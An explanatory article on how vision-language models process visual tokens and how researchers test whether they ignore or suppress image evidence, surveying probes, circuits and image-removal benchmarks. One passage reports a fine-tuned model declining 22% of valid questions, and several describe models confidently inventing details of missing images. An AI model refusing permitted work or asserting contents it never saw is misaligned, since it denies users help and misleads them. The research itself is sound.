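# Circuits and sparse autoencoder features that suppress visual tokens in vision-language models

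## Visual tokens, and what it means for a component to suppress them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a car and ask what colour it is. Most of these models join a language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into a sequence of vectors. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, alongside the words of the question.

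A vision-language model's answer often depends less on the image than one would expect. For example, a model may call a blue banana yellow even though its visual tokens correctly encode the colour blue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute, have looked for the parts responsible. Some parts may work against the visual information, or a stronger signal from memory may outweigh it without any part suppressing it. Either would produce the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works and a definition of suppression that an experiment can test.

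### From image to visual tokens

Google's open Gemma 3 models, for example, divide an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). SigLIP, a vision encoder with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector. In this type of encoder, every patch can draw on every other, so the vector for a patch of banana skin also contains information about its surroundings. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 × 56 pixels.

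The last step is the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used the simplest possible projector for their model LLaVA, a single matrix:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Here Z is the encoder's output, W is the trained matrix and H is the sequence of visual tokens. The first stage of training adjusted only W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The encoder and the language model were frozen, so W had to map Z to vectors that the language model could already use.

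Newer models handle visual input differently, and some of the differences matter for experiments. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token with a small two-layer network. It also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). IBM's Granite models likewise add visual features at several layers (*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Deleting the visual tokens at the input of such a model leaves some of the visual information in place. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder, in which one matrix multiplication turns raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into visual tokens. The other Gemma 4 models keep an encoder and cap each image at between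 70 and 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting.

### How the language model reads them

Once projected, the patch vectors sit in the input sequence like any other token vectors, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL. From there on, the model is a transformer, the architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It keeps one vector for each position in the sequence and updates it in each of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately.

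The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The dot product of a query at one position and a key at another measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of d<sub>k</sub>, the number of dimensions in a key, keeps these scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights. A position's key therefore controls how much of its value enters the output. A visual token whose value clearly encodes "blue" adds almost nothing if its key matches no query. Because the weights sum to one, giving more weight to text also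 leaves less for the image.

M is the causal mask, which is zero for permitted pairs of positions and minus infinity wherever a token would otherwise attend to a later one. Images usually come before the question. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that the text can therefore attend to the visual tokens but not the reverse, so the image's keys and values depend on the image alone. Gemma 3 departs from strict causal masking by letting visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. The encoder-free Gemma 4 model places text first, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), so its visual tokens can pick up information from the words. Removing visual tokens from that model may also remove some of the text's influence.

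The MLP layers apply the same small network to each position separately, transforming the information already there. They also seem to hold much of what a model has memorised. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that identify them as the main store of factual knowledge, which would include the fact that bananas are yellow. Because MLP layers cannot move information between positions, visual information can reach the position where the answer appears only through attention heads.

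Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the running vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the sum until a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading information and writing its negative.

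At the last position the model multiplies the finished vector by an output matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of a word is again a sum:

$$\text{score}(\text{blue}) = \sum_c u_{\text{blue}} \cdot o_c$$

The vector o<sub>c</sub> is what component c added to the stream at that position, and u<sub>blue</sub> is the direction that the output matrix assigns to "blue". Each term can be positive, negative or close to zero, so a component needs no special mechanism to lower a word's score.

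### Four reasons why an image may not affect an answer

Take the photograph of a blue banana, the question "What colour is this banana?" and the answer "yellow".

The blueness may never have made it into the visual tokens. Either the encoder or the projector can discard a detail, which we will call encoding loss. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection and found that the neighbour sets diverged by 40–60%. The areas of an image where projection lost the most information also predicted where models struggled with questions.

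Or the tokens may carry the colour, but later tokens attend to them too little, so the information stays at the image positions and never reaches the answer.

A third possibility is competition. Some heads read "blue" from the image and raise its score, but other components, drawing on the prior, raise the score of "yellow" by more. The model then answers "yellow" even though no component suppresses the visual information.

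Finally, a component can suppress the visual answer by lowering its score. The best-understood precedent is in a text-only model. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because that word is already in the text. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues attributed 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism, and the head improves the model's predictions overall. A visual counterpart would attend to the blue patches and lower the score of "blue". The GPT-2 result makes such a head plausible but isn't evidence that vision-language models contain one.

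The final answer is "yellow" in all four cases. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, make this point for a simpler division, between evidence the model never encoded and evidence it encoded but didn't use. They separate the two with a probe, a small classifier trained on internal activations, and estimate that encoding loss explains only a minority of the errors in the two models they tested. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar result. On 83 samples where Qwen3-VL's output hardly responded to changes in the image, the vision encoders of six models still told altered images from unaltered ones with 72–79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a classifier recovered "blue" from the activations equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow".

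Results of this kind are evidence against encoding loss. They are much less useful for distinguishing the other three explanations, because a probe can find "blue" in the visual tokens whether later heads skip those tokens, a memory outweighs them, or a head subtracts their contribution. Even information that a probe can read at a later position may not affect the answer. Experiments in *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) and *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) support this point.

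Finer error labels do not show whether a component suppressed the visual answer either. Zhang sorts errors into perception failures, cases where the right answer is encoded but disconnected, and "prior override". An error is labelled prior override whenever the wrong answer matches the model's habitual bias, such as "yes" from a model that says "yes" too often. It would also get that label if a head had suppressed the visual answer and left the habitual one in place. Zhang states that the labels describe observable conditions and do not by themselves establish a cause.

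### A working definition of suppression

Separating competition from suppression requires an experiment that changes both the image and the model. In this experiment, the gap is the model's score for "blue" minus its score for "yellow", and U is the gap on the photograph of the blue banana minus the gap on the same photograph in grey. U measures how much the visible colour affects the answer. A component suppresses vision if removing it raises U, and removing comparable components picked at random does not raise U in the same way.

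The random comparison is needed because any damage to a model can change its scores. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar control, comparing the effect of removing the most important heads for a task with that of removing the same number of unimportant heads.

In an invented example, the visual route adds 3 to "blue" on the blue photograph, a memory head adds 2 to "yellow", and another head subtracts 2 from "blue". The totals are 1 for "blue" and 2 for "yellow", so the model answers "yellow". Removing the memory head makes "blue" win by 1 to 0, and removing the subtracting head instead makes it win by 3 to 2. Both removals change the score for "blue" minus the score for "yellow" from −1 to +1, so we can't tell from the blue photograph alone which head is a competitor and which is a suppressor.

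The grey photograph shows why. Suppose the visual route now adds nothing to either word, the subtracting head stays at zero because it has no blue to react to, and the memory head still adds 2 to "yellow" because the picture still shows a banana.

| Model | Gap, blue photo | Gap, grey photo | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Without the memory head | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the subtracting head | +1 | −2 | 3 |

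Removing the memory head leaves U at 1. The image contributes as much as before, but there is less to counteract it. Removing the subtracting head raises U to 3, so only that head meets the definition.

The second image should differ from the first in the detail at issue and in as little else as possible. If it were blank, a memory head that fires only when the image contains a banana would not fire on it. The gap on the blank image would be 0, U would start at −1, and removing the memory head would raise U to +1. The head would then be mistaken for a suppressor when it is only a competitor.

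A head that subtracts 2 from "blue" regardless of the picture also fails the test. If it replaced the subtracting head above, U would be 3 both before and after the removal. It should fail, because it is biased against a word and is therefore part of the prior.

The definition specifies an effect but not a mechanism. A head that doesn't directly change the score of "blue" but draws a later head's attention away from the visual tokens would count as a suppressor, because removing it strengthens the visual route. So when no head attends to the visual tokens, suppression may be the cause, but this can also happen without suppression.

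Contributions in real models also do not add up as neatly as in the table. McDougall and colleagues describe self-repair, in which later components change their output after an experimenter removes an earlier one. If the experimenter removes a head that copies "love", the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, so the score falls by less than the copying head's own contribution. U therefore has to come from running the altered model on both images, rather than from adding and subtracting contributions recorded in the intact model.

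Published papers use the word more loosely. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for suppressing heads in text models by replacing each head's output in turn with its average and picking the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the right name over a repeated wrong one. This method measures a change in the gap between the two names, without using a second version of the input. Lietzow and colleagues measure a different property. They call a head "suppressing" if copying its activation from one run into another pushes the answer away from the first run's answer.

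### Circuits, features and open weights

The term "feature" in this research goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that represents something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Directions are often more useful than single neurons because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In language models, researchers now usually obtain features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

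A circuit is a small part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. It consists of features and the weighted connections between them, though studies of transformers often use coarser components, namely whole attention heads and MLP layers. In the banana example, the circuit would include the heads that carry "blue" forward, the memory head and the subtracting head.

Finding these components requires reading and overwriting a model's activations while it runs. Lietzow and colleagues did this with a software library called NNsight. Companies that offer a model only as an online service do not expose its activations, so outsiders can swap the image and compare answers but cannot disable an attention head. The work therefore depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.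 It also tends to use small models. Lietzow and colleagues tested five models with between 3 and 10 billion parameters, a range they describe as common in this kind of research, and they caution that larger models may handle conflicts between image and memory differently.

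## Tests that compare answers with and without the image

Researchers have tested both the strongest commercial models and small open ones by swapping or removing the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images that did not exist, then removed the images from standard benchmarks to measure how far accuracy fell.

### Questions about images that do not exist

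The Stanford group wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that make sense only with a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to satellite views. A good reply points out that the image is missing. A reply counts as a mirage if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt.

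The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. Gemini 3 Pro answered the licence plate question with "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

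The mirage rate depends a lot on the prompt's wording. Telling models to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts often do, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Mirages were rarer in the companies' own chat apps, but came back when the researchers typed "Number of attachments: 1" into the prompt. The grading also counted mirages fairly generously. GPT-5 checked each reply for uncertainty or a mention of the missing image, and any reply with neither counted as a mirage.

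Phantom-0 measures whether a model reports that its input is incomplete. A model's failure to report a missing image can't be due to suppression, because without an image there are no visual tokens to suppress.

### Benchmark accuracy without the images

The benchmark experiment comes closer to the question, because it compares the same model with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, and computed

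$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Without the image, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses, though. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 right (48%) without images and 76% with them, which gives a mirage score of 63%. Guessing at random among four options would give 25% accuracy, and so a mirage score of 33%. On the yes/no radiology questions in another of the six benchmarks, guessing would get about half right. GPT-5.1's 48% on MMMU-Pro is still well above chance, so the question text does contain many clues to the answers.

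The clearest example of how much a question's text can give away is Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. Researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It had been trained on questions from the same source, an advantage the radiologists presumably didn't have. The result is therefore strong evidence of regularities in ReXVQA's questions and answers, but no evidence about how a vision-language model would use an X-ray.

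Another experiment compared two ways of leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 received either the question with no mention of the missing image, or the question with a note that the image was missing and a request for its best guess. Asking it to guess lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and unchanged in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model behaves as though an image exists, it works in a different mode and uses cues in the question that it otherwise would not. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference, and the experiment covered only one model. Whatever the mechanism, benchmark designers who screen out text-answerable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

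### Later models and other benchmarks

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, using 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks. The value of the image varied enormously. These are the models' average accuracies on seven of the ten:

| Benchmark | Material | Without image | With image |
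|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert medical questions | 41% | 43% |

Without an image, the models also declined to answer 43% of the time on DocVQA but almost never on MicroVQA. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images, so its accuracy figures are based only on the rest.

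Several 2026 benchmarks are much harder to answer from the text alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts without the images and other media. It passed 67 at least once, about what guessing would produce on two-way questions. On the basic questions of *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 percentage points without the images. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions, removing the images lowered accuracy from 36% to 21%. Without images, the models acknowledged in only 9.2% of their answers that something was missing.

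So a headline like "models keep 70–80% of their accuracy without images" is largely a fact about which benchmarks the researchers chose.

### What a score without images leaves open

If a model answers a question correctly both with and without its image, it may have ignored the image when it had one, or it may have read the answer off the image even though it could guess it without. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana in an ordinary photograph could answer "yellow" either way. *Mirage Probes* (2026) starts from the point that the output alone cannot show whether a model ignored an image it was given, and looks for traces of the difference in internal activations.

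Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and their own data contain good evidence that models do. They propose a cleaning procedure, B-Clean, that deletes every question at least one candidate model answered correctly without the image. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 67% with images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73%. All three candidates had missed these questions without the image, so the images must have made a large difference. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with images, roughly what random choice among five options would give. The images hardly helped there, but the scores don't show whether the encoder lost the detail, a prior outweighed it, or the models lacked the biological knowledge.

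B-Clean deletes about three quarters of each benchmark, but text alone may not be enough to answer all the deleted questions, because models can also guess correctly. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would choose the right option on 58% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58). Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of their five models was right without the image on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from uniform guessing. They put more weight on open-ended questions, which are hard to get right by luck. At least one model answered 17.5% of those correctly without the image.

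Removing the image also changes how the model processes the text, because attention that would have gone to the visual tokens goes to the text instead. Comparing runs with and without the image therefore can't isolate what the image contributed to a particular answer.

### Blank images and images that contradict the question

Some of this problem goes away if the model always gets an image and the experimenter changes what it shows. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) paired questions with the right image, a black image, a different image of the same kind, or an image from another field. In the last two cases, the text and the image contradict each other. For example, the question may presuppose a lesion when the picture shows something else.

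On the black and mismatched images, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt 76% of the time, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. (These are shares of the items with a bad image. Miah and colleagues report the same results as shares of all items, for which the maximum is 75%.) The rates dropped to about 15%, 16% and 24% when the prompt also asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. The models can evidently detect most mismatches, but their answers to an ordinary prompt mostly don't reflect this.

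However, the judge in the ordinary-prompt test read only the text of each reply, so a confident, accurate description of the wrong picture would count against the model. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of the image the model had received, and did not count replies that described that image correctly or flagged the problem. With this judge, the mirage rate for ten open models ranged from 45% to 88%, compared with 70% to 98% with a text-only judge. Human labels suggest that both judges still overcount mirages.

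Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 74% of blank images, 38% of mismatched images from the same field and 24% of images from another field. If the model ignored its visual tokens, it would give the same answer each time and the three rates would be equal. The content of the image therefore affects the model's answers, at least often enough to prevent many mirages.

Why do models answer at all when the image is useless? Ahmed and colleagues blame the training objective. Take the best possible model, and the best possible model that ignores images. Under the standard loss, the gap between them is

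$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image V provides about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this information is close to zero, and training only weakly favors a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. Training data also contain almost no blank or mismatched images, so models don't learn to decline to answer when they get one.

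Their fine-tuning experiments fit this account. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on only correctly matched images raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and mismatched images, with a refusal as the target answer, lowered the rate to 6%, but the model then also declined 22% of valid questions. These results don't require a component that suppresses vision, because a model trained only on questions with answers may have learned to always answer.

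### Recoloured objects

The cleanest behavioural test changes one visible property but keeps the object the same. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this, called Visual CounterFact, in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They collected objects with a well-known colour, found a photograph of each on a white background, and shifted the object's hue while preserving its texture and shading. They chose each new colour from the five common colours that were least likely for that object according to the model LLaVA-NeXT. The dataset has 575 of these counterfactual images, such as a blue strawberry, each with a normally coloured counterpart. Another 877 images reverse relative sizes, for example by making a fly bigger than a strawberry.

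Golovanevsky and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, all with about 7 billion parameters, two questions about each image, one to be answered from the image ("What color is this strawberry?") and one from memory ("What color are most strawberries?"). When the object had been recoloured, the models answered the first question correctly 82–84% of the time, and most of their errors were near misses such as gold for orange. They answered the second question correctly only 38–47% of the time, compared with 84–87% when the photograph showed the usual colour. The models had learned the usual colours but often gave the colour in the picture instead.

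Lietzow and colleagues repeated the test on 469 of the colour images with five open models, and changed the memory question to "What color is a strawberry usually?". Accuracy was 86–96% whenever the image and the requested answer did not conflict. With a recoloured object and the "usually" question, it fell to these levels:

| Model | Accuracy under conflict |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% |
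| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% |

The larger model did better within each family, but size is not the whole story, given the gap between the two 7B models.

When asked directly about the colour of a single object on a white background, models usually answer from the image, and they often do so even when they should answer from memory. This is the opposite of the failure in the banana example. It matters when searching for suppression with this dataset because "red" is the correct answer to the "usually" question about a picture of a blue strawberry, so a head that pushes "blue" down helps the model answer correctly. Such a head might still meet the definition of a suppressor, but finding it would not explain why a model calls a blue strawberry red when asked about the one in the picture.

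## What can be read from internal states when the answer ignores the image

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may still encode the color blue in its activations. Comparing answers can't show whether it does, so several groups have tried to read the activations directly. The simplest tool is a linear probe.

### Linear probes and chance

To build a probe for "blue", a researcher runs the model on many labelled images, records the activation vector h at a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

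$$p(\text{blue} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

comes out close to 1 for blue objects and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model stays frozen throughout. The researcher then tries the probe on new images, and if its accuracy beats chance, some direction in the activations varies with the colour.

Chance accuracy depends on how common each class is. With two equally common classes it is 50%, but if 70% of the test objects are not blue, a probe that always predicts the majority class, "not blue", scores 70%. A stricter check is to give the model blank images and measure how well a probe does on those. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) used both baselines to test whether probes could recover the usual colour of objects shown in greyscale. The probes scored close to the majority-class baseline on blank images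 and substantially higher on greyscale pictures, at least after the features had passed from the vision encoder through the component that prepares them for the language model.

A probe can decode "yellow" from a picture of a banana that contains no yellow, presumably because the banana's shape predicts its colour. A probe result is therefore much more convincing when the object in the picture has an unusual colour.

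Failing to read something from an internal state is also weak evidence that it is absent. The logit lens, a popular tool, passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer to see which word it makes most likely. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared visual tokens with the model's internal representations of text taken from full sentences. Across 15 models, this made most visual tokens interpretable at every layer and revealed much content that the logit lens had missed.

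### How often the evidence is there when the answer is wrong

Veikherman and colleagues measured the share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence it needed. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs. They used the logit lens to rank the right word against its alternatives for every visual token on the object at every layer, then trained a small classifier on the rankings. They used a second probe to check whether the model had located the object.

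By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred although the evidence was encoded. The probe makes mistakes of its own, though, and the ones that matter most here are false alarms, which would inflate both figures. To allow for them, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then reported no evidence. This gives a lower bound:

$$\text{encoded share} \geq 1 - \frac{\text{no evidence found, original image}}{\text{no evidence found, noisy image}}$$

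Both rates are shares of the errors. For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%, and the published bound implies a denominator of about 69%. Missing evidence can therefore account for at most 22.5% of the errors, so the evidence is encoded in at least 77.5% of them. The corresponding lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

This assumes that the probe reports "no evidence" at least as often when the attribute is missing as when the object is noisy. The assumption could fail if the probe partly infers the attribute from the kind of object, because noise also hides the kind of object. Still, false alarms would have to be very common before encoding loss became the main cause of these errors.

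### What attention heads could copy from the image

The values at the visual positions are a natural next place to look, since they are what attention heads copy forward. Liu and colleagues examined them in three models, mainly LLaVA-OneVision 7B, on six tasks:

- separating an object from its background after five examples
- finding a similar object across several pictures
- marking the region that belongs to a named class
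- marking the region that a phrase describes
- matching points between two pictures, such as the same ear on two cats
- following an object's outline through a video

Only the first task used a trained linear classifier. The others mostly compared vectors directly. To match an ear, for example, the researchers took the vector at the ear's position in one picture and looked for its nearest neighbour in the other. Direct comparison makes it harder to object that the probe itself learned the task.

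The best values beat the projector's output, the visual tokens that enter the language model, on all six tasks. On matching points, they scored 46.1% against 36.9%, so the language model's early layers evidently do useful visual processing. The comparison somewhat favors the values, because each of their scores is the best of 112 combinations of layer and head. The original SigLIP encoder, before it was trained as part of a vision-language model, still beat the values on three of the six tasks.

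Performance also rises and falls with depth. Average segmentation scores climb until layers 14–15 of 28 and then drop steeply, while point matching improves sharply in layers 7–10 and declines afterwards. It would be tempting to call the decline suppression. But with the image placed first, the values are the same whatever the user asks, so the decline can't explain why a model uses an image for one question and not for another. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn to producing text. (When they put a relevant caption or label *before* the image, the values improved slightly on most tasks, and a random sentence made them slightly worse.)

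Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. According to Veikherman and colleagues' summary, information that is easy to recover from the vision encoder's intermediate layers may not influence the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that complete vision-language models can do worse than their own visual encoders.

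The most direct evidence from Liu and colleagues comes from tasks where they both asked the model a question in words and computed an answer from its values. For art style, they showed the model a reference picture and asked which of two others shared its style. To compute an answer from the values, they averaged them within each picture and chose the option whose average was closest in direction to the reference's.

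| Task | Chance | Model right | Values right | Values right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 25% | 36% | 41% | 7.5% |
| Art style | 50% | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Visual similarity | 50% | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% |

On a third of the art-style questions, the values contained the right answer but the model gave the wrong one. The model was right on only 53.8% of the art-style questions overall, barely better than a coin flip. If its answers were unrelated to the values, the expected overlap would be 0.811 × 0.462, or about 37%. So the 33.3% looks more like the result of a model that can hardly do the task than of one that detects the style and overrides it. The researchers averaged hundreds of vectors per picture and compared the averages, and the model may have no heads that do anything similar.

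Visual similarity gives better evidence of unused information. The model can clearly do this task, yet on 18.5% of the questions it answered wrongly while its values contained the right answer. This result doesn't show whether something blocked the information or the model never retrieved it.

### Redrawing the image from the last layer

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the whole image rather than probe for one property. They took the visual tokens after the final layer of a frozen model and passed them through a small trained transformer into an image generator. The test images showed animals with the wrong number of legs. All three models tested, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, scored close to zero on questions about these images.

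Yet the reconstructions showed the extra legs. Two human annotators counted the legs in each reconstruction, and the count matched the altered picture in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The reconstructions lost fine texture but were closer to the altered picture than to a normal picture of the same animal on all four image-similarity measures.

An image generator can also invent detail that researchers mistake for information in the hidden states. *Do You Remember? (2026)* describes reconstructions from a language model's hidden states that seemed to preserve the outline of a face and the skin tone. A controlled experiment later traced these details to what the decoder had learned about faces in general. That model represented images differently, as discrete codes, but the same mistake could occur with the models discussed here.

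Li and colleagues have a good answer to the concern that the generator might invent details in the drawing. They trained the generator and the transformer feeding it only on real photographs, so any invented detail should pull the drawing towards the normal number of legs. A fifth leg on a dog therefore has to come from the tokens.

The experiment can't show that the model used the leg count. No later layer reads the final-layer visual tokens, so nothing in them at that point can reach the answer. Still, when the visual tokens depend only on the image, any information left in them at the final layer must have been present in some form at every earlier layer, where later text positions could in principle have attended to it. But a single attention head might not have been able to extract it, because it is far less capable than the six-layer transformer and image generator used to read the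 tokens.

### Probing for mirages

*Mirage Probes* looks for a sign that the model is answering without using the image, whereas the studies discussed so far look for the image's content. Asadi and colleagues had suggested that whatever produces confident answers when the image is missing might also operate when it is present. The answer alone doesn't show whether this is happening, so *Mirage Probes* needed a substitute label.

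They ran each question with and without its image and compared the two responses. They labelled the with-image response "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts), and "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image expressed uncertainty or pointed out that the image was missing. They discarded ambiguous cases.

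These labels are rough. A model that reads an answer off the image but would have guessed the same answer without it gets a mirage label. The other label depends only on what the model wrote without an image, so it describes how the model handles a missing image.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each question four times, and sometimes the rewording alone changed the response's label. They then paired a mirage-like response with a non-mirage-like one about the same image and nearly the same question, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning which topics produce mirages. They also trained a simple Naive Bayes text classifier on the words and word pairs in the responses. If the probe can't beat that classifier, it may only be detecting differences in wording.

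These are the accuracies for linear probes on the residual stream, with training on the pairs and testing on a balanced set of other responses:

| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
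| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probe beats the text classifier in every row, but the margins vary widely. It has a clear lead on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, while on Qwen's other two benchmarks it is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained on all labelled responses instead of the pairs, the text classifier beat the linear residual-stream probe on every benchmark for both models, which is a good reason to use the pairs. Naive Bayes is a crude text classifier, so the probe's lead over it rules out little beyond simple vocabulary differences as an explanation.

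Probes on attention outputs did better, reaching 81% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. But this is the best test score among all heads and layers, and with so many candidates some will score well by luck.

The highest scores come from a different kind of probe, which reads the activations with the image minus those without it. When trained on pairs, these probes reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. *Mirage Probes* proposes using them as mirage detectors.

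That has a serious problem, because the labels come from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and the probe's input is the difference between its activations with and without the image. If the model was processing its own reply, "I can't see an image", in the run without an image, the probe could recover the label just by detecting that reply. The paper doesn't specify which response the no-image run contained. If both runs contained the same response, much less information about the label would leak into the probe's input, but the activation difference would still measure how much the image changes the model's processing, which is close to what the label measures.

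The text classifier doesn't rule this out, because it received only the with-image response. A program given both responses could reproduce every label by applying the researchers' rules. The 97% therefore isn't good evidence of a hidden mirage signal, and the 57–75% from ordinary linear probes is more informative.

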